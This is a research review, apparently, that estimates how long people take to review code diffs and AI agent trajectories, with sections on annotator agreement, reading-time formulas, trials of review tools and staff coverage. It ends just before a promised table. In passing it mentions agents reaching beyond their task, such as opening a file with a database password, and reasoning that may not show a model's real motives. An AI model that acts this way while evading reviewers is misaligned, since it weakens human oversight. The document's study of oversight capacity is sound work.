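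This arrangement spreads the set-up time over many runs. It should work well for evaluations, where many agents attempt the same tasks, but less well for a company's ordinary work, where each task may occur only once.

The annotators worked backwards from the failing test to the earliest decision that caused it. They also labelled every step with its stage of the work, such as installing software or editing code. Two people independently labelled a random 15% of runs, and their kappa for the critical step was 0.73, well above the rough equivalent of 0.4 in *LongRCA Bench*. These runs were much shorter, averaging 20 to 44 steps depending on the agent software, and the annotators knew the correct solution. Either difference could account for the higher agreement.

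### When two people check the same draft

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest annotator agreement on long coding runs, with annotators working from a model's draft. It studied 1,794 runs by command-line agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, two of the four human annotators independently read the complete record, checked the evidence and settled every label.

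The annotators marked when the decisive error occurred, when the agent could in practice no longer recover, and when the first sign of trouble became visible. They also labelled the cause. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94.

Zhao and colleagues don't state how long any of this took. If the annotators split the failed runs equally, each would have 592. For illustration, half an hour per run would take each annotator 296 hours, or more than seven working weeks, while ten minutes per run would take about 99 hours.

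The draft may account for some of the high agreement, because two people who accept the same suggestion agree even if it is wrong. Suppose two people label 100 runs from the same draft. In 70 runs, both accept the draft's step without much thought. In the other 30, they decide for themselves and choose the same step in 12, which is the 40% rate from *LongRCA Bench*. They would agree on 82 runs even if the draft were wrong in half of the 70.

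A good draft can also raise agreement for a better reason, by pointing both annotators to a decisive line that one of them would have missed. Researchers could separate these effects by having some annotators work without a draft, or by inserting deliberate mistakes into some drafts and counting how many of the mistakes annotators correct. Zhao and colleagues do not report doing either.

Other differences also made agreement easier to reach in their project than in *LongRCA Bench*. The failed runs had a median of 27 steps, compared with 145 in *LongRCA Bench*, so there were fewer places to disagree about. For the three points in time, the researchers used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. If one person chose step 7 and another chose step 8, exact matching would treat this as a disagreement, but the weighted measure would reduce the score only slightly.

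For their main collection of 486 failed runs, Qi and colleagues gave annotators drafts from three models. Three people labelled each run, and they could also see details of the failure, such as which tests had failed. Kappa for the critical step was 0.91 on customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on software runs, which averaged 120.

The researchers compared each model's choice with the final human label to check whether the drafts had swayed the annotators. The closest model matched 76.8% of the labels for customer service and 55.8% for software, so the annotators did not simply follow one model. But annotators who always picked one of the three suggestions could produce the same pattern. Measuring how often the annotators chose a step that no model had proposed would be a better test.

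The 0.67 for software is also higher because the researchers removed 24 of the 110 runs they had labelled, those in which all three annotators chose different steps. In the remaining 86, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time. Including the 24 runs lowers this to about 52%, much closer to the figure for *LongRCA Bench*. These figures imply that all three annotators agreed on about 43 of the 110 runs.

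*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling tool that records whether each answer came from a person or a model, and prevents model suggestions from overwriting a person's decisions. Researchers could use that record to study the influence of drafts by counting how many suggestions people left unchanged. The model takes three to five seconds to label a run, but this does not show how long a person takes to check it. The reported kappa of 0.82 measures agreement between two models on only 22 answers.

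The table lists the figures for human annotators. Lengths are means, and a "step" can be a single message in one project and a whole turn in another.

| Project | What people marked | Length of run | People per run | Help from a model | Agreement | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Root cause of failure | 156 steps | 1 to 3 | Factual summaries | 40.3% exact | 30–40 minutes |
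| Qi and colleagues, pilot | Every error | 27 steps | 3 | None reported | Kappa 0.54 | None found |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | Critical error | 29 steps | 3 | Three drafts | Kappa 0.91 | None found |
| Qi and colleagues, software | Critical error | 120 steps | 3 | Three drafts | Kappa 0.67 | None found |
| Liang and colleagues | Critical error, cause and repair | 73 messages | 1 | Suggested regions | Not measured | None found |
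| Zhao and colleagues | Stages and cause of failure | 42 steps | 2 | One draft | Kappa 0.78–0.94 | None found |
| Li and colleagues | Critical error and stage of each step | 20–44 steps | 1, or 2 for 15% of runs | None reported | Kappa 0.73 | None found |

### Known failures and runs nobody has flagged

The only reported time is for finding the cause of a known failure. A reviewer doing that can stop once they find the cause, but screening for unflagged misbehaviour has no such stopping point. The annotation projects could also drop runs that had no clear answer, which someone screening ordinary runs can't do.

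Hindsight can make an early error much easier to find. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong place. The first visible error, at step 23, was a version-control message that the folder was not a project. A reviewer who starts from that message can trace the problem back to step 2, while one reading forwards sees a command with no output, followed by 20 steps of apparently normal work.

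The researchers also tested how well a model could detect, from only the beginning of a run and without being given the outcome, that the agent had already lost the chance to recover. The model detected 18% of these cases when given only the task's name, and 29% when given the task's main requirements. People might do better, but they would also need to know the requirements to recognise that an agent had ignored one. Learning them adds to the set-up time for each unfamiliar task.

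Screening also means reading runs that succeeded. In the same study, 71% of successful runs included at least one error from which the agent recovered. Huang and colleagues show a run that reached the correct answer even though one agent's reasoning contradicted its own check of that answer. A reviewer has to decide whether each such flaw matters, and the students in the *TRAJDEBUG* pilot agreed least on that judgement.

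People who read for one purpose can leave other kinds of problems unrecorded. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) re-examined runs from Who&When, which people had already labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. They found by a simple text search that 26 of 58 runs in one part of the collection had ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Most of the human labels for these runs blamed a different agent.

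The original annotators' task had no label for this kind of failure, so they weren't necessarily careless. Wang and colleagues added one only after a pilot, in which a model read 20 runs in full, revealed the problem. The search was quick once they knew what to look for.

Even a small change in the question can change which step is identified. The same researchers had human annotators look for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, then had a model look for the earliest error that led to it. In 37 of 88 runs, the model's step came before the annotators' step. Both can be right, but the earlier error may take longer to find because its effects are spread over more of the run.

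In the delivery example, the agent fixed the fault and its tests passed. A collection of failed runs would exclude this run, so no annotator would have seen the agent open the file with the database password. Screening a run for such steps could take more than 30 to 40 minutes, or it could take less because the reviewer doesn't have to trace causes or justify a label. None of the projects in the table timed this kind of reading.

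### Records too long for one reader

Investigators sometimes face far more material than annotation projects do, partly because those projects can leave out the longest runs. Wang and colleagues used a model to read and label 95 failed runs in full, and dropped seven records of more than 200,000 characters because, they explained, no human or model reads that much in one pass. At about four characters per token, their limit is roughly 50,000 tokens, less than the average run in *SearchAuditor*. Pilditch and colleagues describe a research run of almost 13 million tokens, about 260 times that limit.

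METR's August 2026 investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, covered about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If each agent had left one trajectory that took 30 to 40 minutes to read, reading them all would take one person 600 to 800 hours, or 15 to 20 weeks of full-time work. METR published the investigation about six weeks after the July incident, so one person could not have read everything at that pace.

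More readers, sampling or automated pre-screening can make such an investigation feasible, but each changes what the reported hours measure. If a model picked out 200 of the 70,000 messages and files and a person spent two days reading them closely, the reported 16 hours would cover only 0.3% of the items and include no time for checking the ones the model passed over.

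## How reviewing time grows with length and missing context

Most trajectories have no measured reviewing time, and neither do most diffs. Anyone who plans to review them has to estimate the time from something easy to count, such as lines or tokens. The simplest estimate adds a fixed set-up time to an amount that grows with length:

```
reviewing time = a + b × L
```

Here a is the set-up time, L is the length, and b is the time per line or token. If the colleague who reviewed the 30-line delivery fix spent two of the six minutes on set-up, the other four went on the 30 lines, so b is 8 seconds per line. At the same pace, a 300-line diff would take 2 + 40 = 42 minutes.

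The review rate would rise from 300 to about 430 lines an hour with no change in reading speed, so a somewhat higher rate on a large diff is not a sign of skimming.

### The cost of splitting a change

If an author splits a diff into k equal parts and each part needs the full set-up, each part takes a + b × L ÷ k to review, and the total is k × a + b × L. The table applies these formulas to a 400-line diff, with an assumed set-up time of ten minutes and the PSP's reading rate of 200 lines an hour.

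| Number of parts | Minutes per part | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 130 |
| 2 | 70 | 140 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 |
| 20 | 16 | 320 |

Splitting the diff in two brings each part within the 60-to-90-minute session limit and adds only ten minutes. With 20 parts, reviewers spend more time on set-up than on reading. The added time is shorter if one person reviews the parts in a row and still remembers the surrounding code, and longest if each part goes to someone new.

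*The effects of change decomposition on code review* tested a split of this kind. Its 28 participants reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files of a small computer game. The changes gave one of the game's enemies a new behaviour and refactored some code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. Half the participants received all the changes in one pull request, and the other half received them split across two.

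The formula predicts a longer total for two pull requests than for one, but participants spent less time reviewing two, with a median of 759 seconds against 831 and a mean of 802 against 853. The difference was far from statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest set-up time. A second pull request could have saved more than five minutes or added almost four, going by the published means and standard deviations. All participants had programmed three features for the game before the review, so they had done much of the set-up before timing began.

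Reviewers whose changes were split into two pull requests opened more of the related files and made one false report of a defect, compared with six in the other group. The two groups found similar numbers of real defects, 17 and 20. The experiment therefore gives some reason to split unrelated changes, but it can't be used to estimate a.

### Files, order and attention

Reviewing time per line also depends on where the line appears in the change, although the formula assumes it is constant. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an online experiment that asked 106 people to review a change with one planted defect in the first file and another in the last. The researchers randomly chose which of the two defective files came first, so differences between the files should largely cancel out. The first file was on screen for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09, or 29% less.

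Participants found a mishandled corner case, an unusual input that the code has to treat separately, 61% of the time when its file came first and 36% when it came last. For the other defect, a missing "break" statement, the shares were 52% and 43%, a difference that chance could explain. According to *Breaking the Alphabet*, the experiment showed that people were 64% less likely to find defects in the last file. That figure seems to be the drop in the odds of finding the corner case alone, while the share of people who found it fell by about 41%.

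Total reviewing time did not predict who found either defect. Time spent may therefore be a poor measure of care, although the experiment did not assign people to longer or shorter reviews.

Many reviewers read files in the order the review tool shows them. Bacchelli (2022), in slides on reviewers' behaviour, reports that more than half of reviews began with the file shown first and that almost 40% of moves between files went to the next one in the list. The usual order is alphabetical, which can separate a function from the code that uses it. In the survey behind *Breaking the Alphabet*, 57.6% of reviewers said that this order made them switch context more. Each switch may add a little set-up time, so a diff spread over many files may take longer to review than one of the same length in a single file. The survey collected opinions and did not measure how long the switches took.

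*Does Order Matter?* looks for a similar pattern in 330,343 pull requests that each changed more than one file. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten additional files would lower the odds by about 60%, which would reduce a 20% chance of a comment to about 9%.

Files listed later were also slightly more likely to appear in a subsequent bug fix, from 56.7% of files in first position to 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because alphabetical order tends to put the same folders late each time, and those folders may hold code that needs more fixes anyway. Comment counts are also only a rough measure of attention.

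### Slower or faster than length

Reviewing time can reasonably grow more slowly than length when the material is repetitive. A large diff may repeat one edit in 50 places, and an agent that runs the same tests 20 times fills its trajectory with nearly identical output. A reviewer who has understood one copy can check the others quickly. But reviewers also speed up because they are tired or bored, and reviewing times alone are not enough to tell which happened.

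Reviewing time can grow faster than length when a reader has to compare each part with earlier ones. In an experiment on working memory, the short-term store people use while processing information, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) planted defects that reviewers could find only by comparing parts of the code. In one change, a function expected a column's old position first and its new position second, but other code passed them in the opposite order. Each part looks fine alone, so a reviewer has to remember one while reading the other. People with more working memory tend to be better at finding such defects.

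The experiment's smallest change had three separate parts, and one of the larger changes had 21. That is seven times as many parts to read but 70 times as many possible pairs to compare, 210 instead of 3. A formula that allows for this has a third term:

```
reviewing time = a + b × n + c × n(n − 1) / 2
```

Here n is the number of parts, b is now the time to read one part, and c is the average time spent comparing a pair. Nobody compares every pair. An average run in *LongRCA Bench* has 156 steps, which make 12,090 pairs. Annotators took 30 to 40 minutes on such a run, which would leave less than a fifth of a second per pair even if they spent no time reading. They must have chosen which steps to compare, and choosing well depends on remembering earlier steps.

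Before their experiment, Baum and colleagues thought it equally possible that a heavier mental load would make people skim or take longer. They more firmly expected people to find a smaller share of the defects in larger changes. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* summarises their result as significantly better performance on small changes.

The measured screen times and comment counts suggest that the time people spend reviewing grows more slowly than length. Reviewers catch a smaller share of defects in later files and larger changes, which suggests that this is partly because they read less closely. The time they would need to catch the same share of defects probably grows at least in proportion to length, and faster where parts depend on each other. This last estimate is an inference, because a non-exhaustive search found no study that measured active minutes across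 a range of sizes while holding the share of defects found constant.

### Why elapsed time can't settle it

Most research on speeding up review has measured how long a change takes to be accepted, according to Kudrjavets and colleagues. They also note that a review of 139 studies, apparently Davila and Nunes's *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), found only four on review time of any kind.

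Waiting time can hide almost all of the effect of a diff's size on elapsed time. Suppose a 41-line diff and a 400-line diff each wait 14 hours, and then the small one takes 12 minutes to read and the large one takes two hours. The large diff takes ten times as long to read, but its elapsed time is only 13% longer. Waiting can also exaggerate the effect of size, because a reviewer may put off a large diff until Friday, which adds days of elapsed time but no reading time. Kudrjavets and colleagues cite a study of Linux that linked the size of a change to the time until reviewers finished with it, but not to the total time until it entered the code, and neither result gives a value for b.

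### A trajectory's reading time from its tokens

For trajectories, the length in tokens is usually available, and two averages convert it into minutes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at roughly three-quarters of an English word. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Most fall between 175 and 300. For the 65,100 tokens of an average failed run in *SearchAuditor*, this gives:

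```
65,100 tokens × 0.75 words per token = 48,825 words
48,825 words ÷ 238 words per minute ≈ 205 minutes
```

This is an estimate of active time for reading the record once, without set-up, checks or notes. Other assumptions about speed and skipping change it a lot:

| How the reviewer reads the 65,100 tokens | Estimated minutes |
|---|---|
| All of it at 238 words a minute | 205 |
| All of it at half that speed | 410 |
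| All of it at double that speed | 103 |
| Tool outputs scanned at 650 words a minute, the rest read at 238 | 107 |
| Tool outputs skipped, the rest read at 238 | 50 |

At double speed, the reviewer covers 476 words a minute, which is hardly normal reading. The reading researcher Ronald Carver proposed five speeds for different purposes, including 450 words a minute for skimming and 650 for scanning, or looking for particular words. Brysbaert found evidence only for a difference between reading and scanning. A reviewer can scan tool outputs for the word "password", but scanning won't reveal that a web page contradicts the agent's summary of it.

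A review can take less than the 205 minutes because reviewers skip some of the text. Tool outputs account for 49,100 of the tokens, and a reviewer may need only a few lines from each. The *LongRCA Bench* annotators seem to have skipped a lot. At 238 words a minute, a person can read about 9,500 to 12,700 tokens in 30 to 40 minutes, or 61 to 81 tokens for each of the 156 steps in an average run. Steps that contain search results or long messages can easily exceed that.

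They are not a maximum either, because people read code far more slowly than prose. If a line of code has 40 characters and a token is about four characters, as OpenAI estimates, a line is about ten tokens. The PSP's 200 lines an hour would then be 2,000 tokens an hour, about a tenth of the speed for non-fiction. If a tenth of the 65,100 tokens were code that needed this kind of inspection, that tenth would take more than three hours, slightly longer than reading the rest at the non-fiction speed.

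The conversion from tokens to words is also unreliable for this material. OpenAI warns that the ratio varies with the language and the method of splitting text, and it's unclear what counts as a word in a file path or a string of random characters. A planner would do better to give prose, code and repetitive output separate values of b, then add up the times.

Run length varies more than reading speed does. In Liang and colleagues' collection, the average failed run ranged from 24,000 tokens for one agent model to 118,300 for another. At 238 words a minute, reading the shorter run would take 76 minutes and the longer one more than six hours. Switching models could therefore multiply the reviewing work even if the number of tasks stayed the same.

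Almost 46% of the critical errors that Liang and colleagues' annotators marked were in the final third of the run. A reviewer who starts at the beginning and loses concentration, as people seem to do in long diffs, would be least attentive where many of the errors are. Starting at the end helps when a run is known to have failed, because the reviewer can work back from the wrong answer, but it is less useful when nobody has flagged the run.

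### Missing context in diffs

Whether a diff is correct often depends on code and requirements outside it. In the change-decomposition experiment, reviewers looked for the classes and functions that used the changed code, checked whether callers (code that runs a function) would still work, and searched for earlier examples for comparison. Such lookups preceded 25 of the 37 correct defect reports. The researchers did not report how long these lookups took.

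Missing context can make very short diffs harder to review than they look. In the pull requests analysed for *Does Order Matter?*, files in changes of around ten files were the least likely to need later bug fixes, and files in very small or very large changes were more likely to need them. The researchers suggest that very small changes may not give reviewers enough context. Another possible explanation is that developers often make small changes to code that already has problems.

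Familiarity reduces lookups, since a reviewer who wrote the surrounding code may already know its callers. The direct evidence for this measures the quality of comments rather than reviewing time. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* cites earlier research in which developers who had previously changed a file made a higher share of useful comments on it. The paper's own experiment balanced its groups for prior knowledge of the game, but it reports no separate reviewing times for people who knew the code. Most reviewers in this experiment and in Baum and colleagues' experiment were new to the code, so their pace may not apply to a team that reviews its own project every day.

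### Missing context in trajectories

A trajectory contains more of the history than a diff, but it can still leave out what a reviewer needs. Suppose an agent deletes a folder called "old-prices". The trajectory includes the command and perhaps a success message, but it may not show what the folder contained, whether a backup existed, or whether another program still used it. To find out, the reviewer needs the files as they were before the deletion, and those may no longer exist.

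An agent's intent is harder to recover. When the agent with the delivery task opened the settings file, it may have been following a search result for "delivery" or looking for credentials. The preceding search supports the innocent explanation. Visible reasoning might support it further, although such reasoning does not always reflect why a model acted. If the developer hides the reasoning, the reviewer has to judge from the actions alone.

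If the agent's reasoning were hidden, an average run in Liang and colleagues' collection would be 15,300 tokens shorter and take about 48 minutes less to read. But the reviewer might spend more than 48 minutes working out why the agent chose each search, so the formula could give a lower estimate for a run that takes longer to review. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by using only models with visible reasoning, but reviewers of ordinary runs can't count on being able to see it.

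### Three lines against 300

The next example adds time for lookups to the formula. All the minutes are invented, apart from the set-up time and pace carried over from the delivery fix. An agent changes the online shop's function for calculating an order's total, so that it subtracts the customer's voucher:

```
- return subtotal
+ voucher = voucher_value(order)
+ return subtotal - voucher
```

The reviewer can read these three lines in 24 seconds. But six other parts of the program use the function, including the checkout, the invoices and the refunds. If the checkout already subtracts the voucher, customers will now get the discount twice. The change also affects free delivery, since a £55 order with a £10 voucher now falls below the £50 minimum. The reviewer can't tell from the diff whether that is right, because it depends on the shop's policy.

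In a second pull request, the agent renames a variable throughout the program. The diff has 300 lines, half removed and half added. The reviewer repeats the rename with a programming tool and compares the result with the agent's version, which would show any other edits. The reviewer then searches for places the tool can't update, such as a report that looks up the variable by its old name.

| | Three-line diff | 300-line rename |
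|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Reading or comparing the changed lines | 24 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Checks outside the diff | 18 minutes for six callers, 5 for the voucher policy | 3 minutes for uses of the old name |
| Total reviewing time | About 25 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Estimate from length alone | 2.4 minutes | 42 minutes |

The rename is the longer change but takes less time to review. The difference in time would be smaller if the reviewer already knew the voucher policy and all six callers, or had to read the rename line by line because they couldn't reproduce it.

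A programming tool can list a function's callers in seconds, so a team could count them before assigning the review and add a few minutes to the time estimate for each one. The team can't count the outside checks a trajectory will need as easily, because a reviewer often learns that a step needs one only after reading it.

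## Trials of tools meant to shorten review

Tools that review code automatically or summarise an agent's run are meant to shorten reviews by reducing how much people have to read and look up. One company has reported large cuts in elapsed time, but a controlled experiment that timed active reviewing found no saving. For trajectories, the clearest savings come from tasks much simpler than a full review.

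### DeputyDev and elapsed time

DeputyDev is an AI reviewer that the healthcare company TATA 1mg built for its own engineers and now also offers to other companies. When someone opens a pull request, the tool gathers the description, the requirements and related code, then posts comments. Khare, Saini and colleagues (2025), who work at TATA 1mg, report in *DeputyDev* on a trial there in July and August 2024.

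The researchers divided each repository's pull requests into three groups of similar size. DeputyDev reviewed one group, and the other two were controls. Comparing the two controls shows how much groups differ without the tool. The researchers dropped the largest 25% and smallest 10% of pull requests, as well as repositories with unbalanced groups, which left 721 pull requests.

| | First control group | Second control group | With DeputyDev |
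|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 244 | 238 | 239 |
| Mean review time | 240 hours | 278 hours | 198 hours |
| Median review time | 46 minutes | 47 minutes | 25 minutes |

Mean review time with DeputyDev was 17.4% lower than in the first control group and 28.8% lower than in the second. The two control means differed by 16%, so chance could account for much of the reduction. The median is stronger evidence, because it was almost the same in both control groups and was 46.4% and 47.5% lower with DeputyDev. Khare and colleagues call the reductions statistically significant but report no test.

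Khare and colleagues also never define when the clock starts and stops. The figures are almost certainly elapsed times. They can't be active reviewing time, because the means multiply out to about 172,000 hours, or 860 for each of 200 engineers, which is more hours than a month has. Khare and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to immediate feedback, which doesn't have to wait for a person to start. Code authors may well benefit from that, but it doesn't mean that reviewers spent less time reading. The trial also didn't measure whether reviewers caught as many defects.

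The paper's figures in minutes are invented to illustrate a point about set-up costs. The tool cuts the review of a 10-line change from 10 minutes to 5 and the review of a 100-line change from 50 minutes to 45. In the formula for reviewing time, set-up falls from about 5.6 minutes to 0.6 and reading speed stays the same. Mean time per change falls by 16.7%, while mean time per line falls by 36.7%, because a fixed saving reduces time per line more for short changes. This could explain why the reported saving per line in the trial was larger than the saving in mean time, but the trial did not measure set-up time.

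The results by size are too inconsistent to support that explanation. For the 72 changes of 201 to 500 lines, time per line with DeputyDev was 8% lower than in one control group and twice as high as in the other.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which average closing times were longer with automated review. The study is apparently *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024). Developers acted on many of the tool's comments but also complained about faulty and irrelevant ones.

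Asking developers whether a tool saved them time isn't a good substitute for measuring the time. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers said a review tool saved them time. Developers in METR's trial also believed their AI tools had saved them time, but their tasks had taken longer with the tools.

### A controlled experiment with GPT-4

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, measured both review time and defects. They asked 29 developers to review small programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe. The six programs, each with a Java and a Python version, ranged from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers planted 48 issues in them, including logic errors, duplicated code and misleading documentation.

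The researchers asked each of the 29 developers to review three different programs, one under each of three conditions, and 18 completed all three reviews. Developers started from nothing in one condition, from a review by GPT-4 in another, and from a review that listed every planted issue in the third. The researchers had written this last starting review themselves but presented it as automatic, to simulate a much better tool. Each condition had 24 reviews of the same set of programs.

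| | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reviewing time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Median reviewing time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Planted issues found | Median 50% | Median 50% | Usually 100% |
| All issues reported, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

The differences in time were not statistically significant. The sample was small, and the researchers excluded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that automated reviews slow people down, but it gives no sign that they save time.

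GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so developers who started from those reviews added little. They reported more issues, but the extra ones tended to be minor. In one program, GPT-4 missed that the code converted numbers to hexadecimal with base 8 instead of 16, which makes the result wrong for every number above 7.

Developers given the complete review still had to read each comment and check it against the code. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 when developers started without a review. Their median total time was about a third longer, but they reported about twice the share of planted issues. A team might reasonably accept the extra time to find more issues, although no real tool can guarantee a complete list.

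A non-exhaustive search found no replication with a model from 2025 or 2026, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, from October 2026, still relies on this experiment. GPT-4 is an old model, so its 42% is a poor guide to what current tools find. The timing result may apply better to current tools, because even a perfect list of issues did not shorten the reviews. But the developers could not know that the list was perfect. People who have used a reliable tool for months might check its comments less carefully, which would save time but let more of its mistakes through.

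The participants also reviewed whole programs that were new to them. A person reviewing a diff in a familiar project has less to read and may need the tool's explanations less.

### Tools for reading trajectories

*AgentGUI* compared a new interface for viewing an agent's run, built by the researchers, with an existing dashboard. The eight participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with the new interface and 145 with the dashboard, and their accuracy was 93% and 80% respectively. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, so the new interface saved about 13 minutes per run. However, they were doing guided look-ups rather than full reviews.

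Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, tested their own search-and-graph tool on five people. Participants had ten minutes to find runs that matched five descriptions, such as a run in which the agent repeated a command at least 20 times. With a plain text viewer, they gave 2 correct answers out of 25, and nobody finished. With the graph tool, they gave 21, and three people finished in five to eight minutes. Everyone used the text viewer first, so practice may have improved their results with the graph tool. A short script could also answer several of the questions.

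*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to a real review. Twelve people judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered a question correctly. They saw either its ordinary step-by-step record or an interface that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. With the new interface, participants took an average of 221 seconds per answer and judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 233 seconds and 73% with the ordinary record. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance.

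The small gain in accuracy came from correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one. Participants made 48 judgements with each interface, half of them on wrong answers, and the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The researchers had based the requirement marks on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly counted as met carried a green tick.

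*From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes a tool that turns a finished run into a diagram of its steps. In a trial with 20 participants, 7 of 23 verdicts were correct without the diagram and 15 of 23 were correct with it. The researchers did not report how long the reviews took. Every run contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the tool could have raised scores just by making people more suspicious.

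In *Atlas* (2026), 14 researchers explored the results of long research runs with and without a visual map of the agent's decisions. Thirteen reported a lower workload with the map. The trial can't show whether the map saved time, because every session was fixed at 20 minutes, or whether it helped participants notice more, because the trial did not score whether their conclusions were right.

| Trial | People | Task | Time, without and with the tool | Correct, without and with the tool |
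|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentGUI* | 8 | Look up facts in a run | 145 and 90 seconds per question | 80% and 93% |
| Jyu and colleagues | 5 | Find runs that match a description | Nobody and three people finished within 10 minutes | 8% and 84% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | Judge an agent's answer | 233 and 221 seconds per answer | 73% and 77% |
| *From Review to Reuse* | 20 | Judge whether a run succeeded | Not reported | 30% and 65% |
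| *Atlas* | 14 | Explore a research run | Fixed at 20 minutes | Not measured |

The tools save the most time when reviewers know what to look for, and almost none when they have to decide whether the work is right. None of these trials involved searching a long agent run for misbehaviour that nobody had flagged.

### How assistance changes the total

A tool saves time when it leaves the reviewer less to read or look up. One that lists the code a change might affect could save a reviewer much of the time spent searching for callers. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Hanam and colleagues in which 11 people did 22 reviews with and without such a tool. Reviewers using it were quick and found more bugs. The tool gave them missing context instead of a verdict on the code, which may be why it did better than GPT-4's reviews.

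Checking the tool's output adds time, as Maddila and colleagues found when reviewers at Meta could see AI-written patches. Annotators who work from a model's draft also spend extra time, because they have to compare each suggested error with the record. A team can avoid this extra time by accepting suggestions unchecked, or by letting an automated review replace a human one, as happened with some pull requests at the company that tripled its volume. But that reduces how much people review without making their reviews faster.

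Assistance also draws reviewers' attention to what the tool marks and away from the rest of the code. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers commented on 484 different lines in total when they started without a review, and 371 when they started from GPT-4's reviews. Reviewers who use the same tool may therefore miss the same problems, which would make a second reviewer less useful.

Labeling code can even lengthen review without making reviewers look more closely, as happened in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. The labels named a fictional AI coding tool, although people had written all the code.

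### When false alarms cancel the saving

Suppose a tool halves the time a reviewer spends reading but also raises false alarms, each of which takes a few minutes to dismiss. If a is the set-up time, R the reading time without the tool, f the number of false alarms and c the minutes each one takes, then:

```
time without the tool = a + R
time with the tool    = a + R / 2 + f × c
minutes saved         = R / 2 − f × c
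break-even            : f = R / (2 × c)
```

For a 100-line diff at the PSP's 200 lines an hour, R is 30 minutes, so the tool saves 15 minutes of reading. If each false alarm takes three minutes, two alarms reduce the saving to nine minutes and five remove it. With eight, the review takes nine minutes longer than it would without the tool.

| Item | Reading time | Saved by halving it | False alarms that cancel the saving |
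|---|---|---|---|
| 30-line delivery fix | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | Fewer than 1 |
| 100-line diff | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 |
| Average failed run in *SearchAuditor* | 205 minutes | 102 minutes | 34 |

Set-up time doesn't affect the saving because the tool doesn't change it. The delivery fix is so short that a single false alarm takes more time than the tool saves. On the long run, the tool can raise many more false alarms and still save time, but three minutes is probably too little to allow for each one, since the reviewer may have to trace earlier steps in the trajectory to dismiss it. At ten minutes each, about ten false alarms would cancel the saving.

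Published rates of false alarms fall on both sides of the break-even point. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 pull requests with human reviews. Only about 40% of the issues that ChatGPT raised and the human reviewers did not were meaningful. GPT-4's reviews in Tufano and colleagues' experiment raised an average of 8.8 issues. If 60% of those were false alarms, each review would contain about five, enough to use up the whole 15 minutes. But the developers in that experiment kept 89% of the issues as valid. At that rate, each review would contain about one false alarm, and the tool would save 12 minutes.

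Both calculations make the tool look better than it is, because they leave out the time a reviewer needs to check the correct comments. If each of the 8.8 comments took three minutes to check, checking would take 26 minutes and the review would be 11 minutes longer than without the tool. Some of that time would be worthwhile if it revealed a serious defect the reviewer would otherwise have missed.

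Even if a tool breaks even on minutes, the reviewer may also miss problems in the half of the diff they no longer read. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 50% of the problems in a diff, and the tool directs them to half the lines, which contain 70% of the problems. If they read those lines as carefully as before, they catch 35% of all the problems. To catch 50% again, they would need to find 71% of the problems in the marked lines, or the tool's comments would have to make up the difference.

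Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after a person has finished their own. That way the tool doesn't steer the person's attention but can still reveal defects the person missed. It can't halve the reading time, because the person has already read the code by then.

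## How much a fixed staff can review

No trial has yet shown a tool that reliably shortens a careful review, so the share of agents' work that people can check depends mainly on how many reviewers there are and how much work arrives:

```
coverage = staff × reviewing minutes per person per day
           / (items per day × mean minutes per item)
```

The numerator is the reviewing time the team has each day, and the denominator is the time a full review of the day's work would take. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so a result above 1 means the team has time to spare. The formula assumes that reviewers take a representative mix of items. A team that picks the short ones will get through more items.

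### Ten reviewers and 2,000 items

Suppose ten people each review for four hours a day, and agents produce 2,000 items a day. The team has 10 × 240 = 2,400 minutes of review time a day. The table shows what the team can cover at three of the per-item review times from earlier sections.

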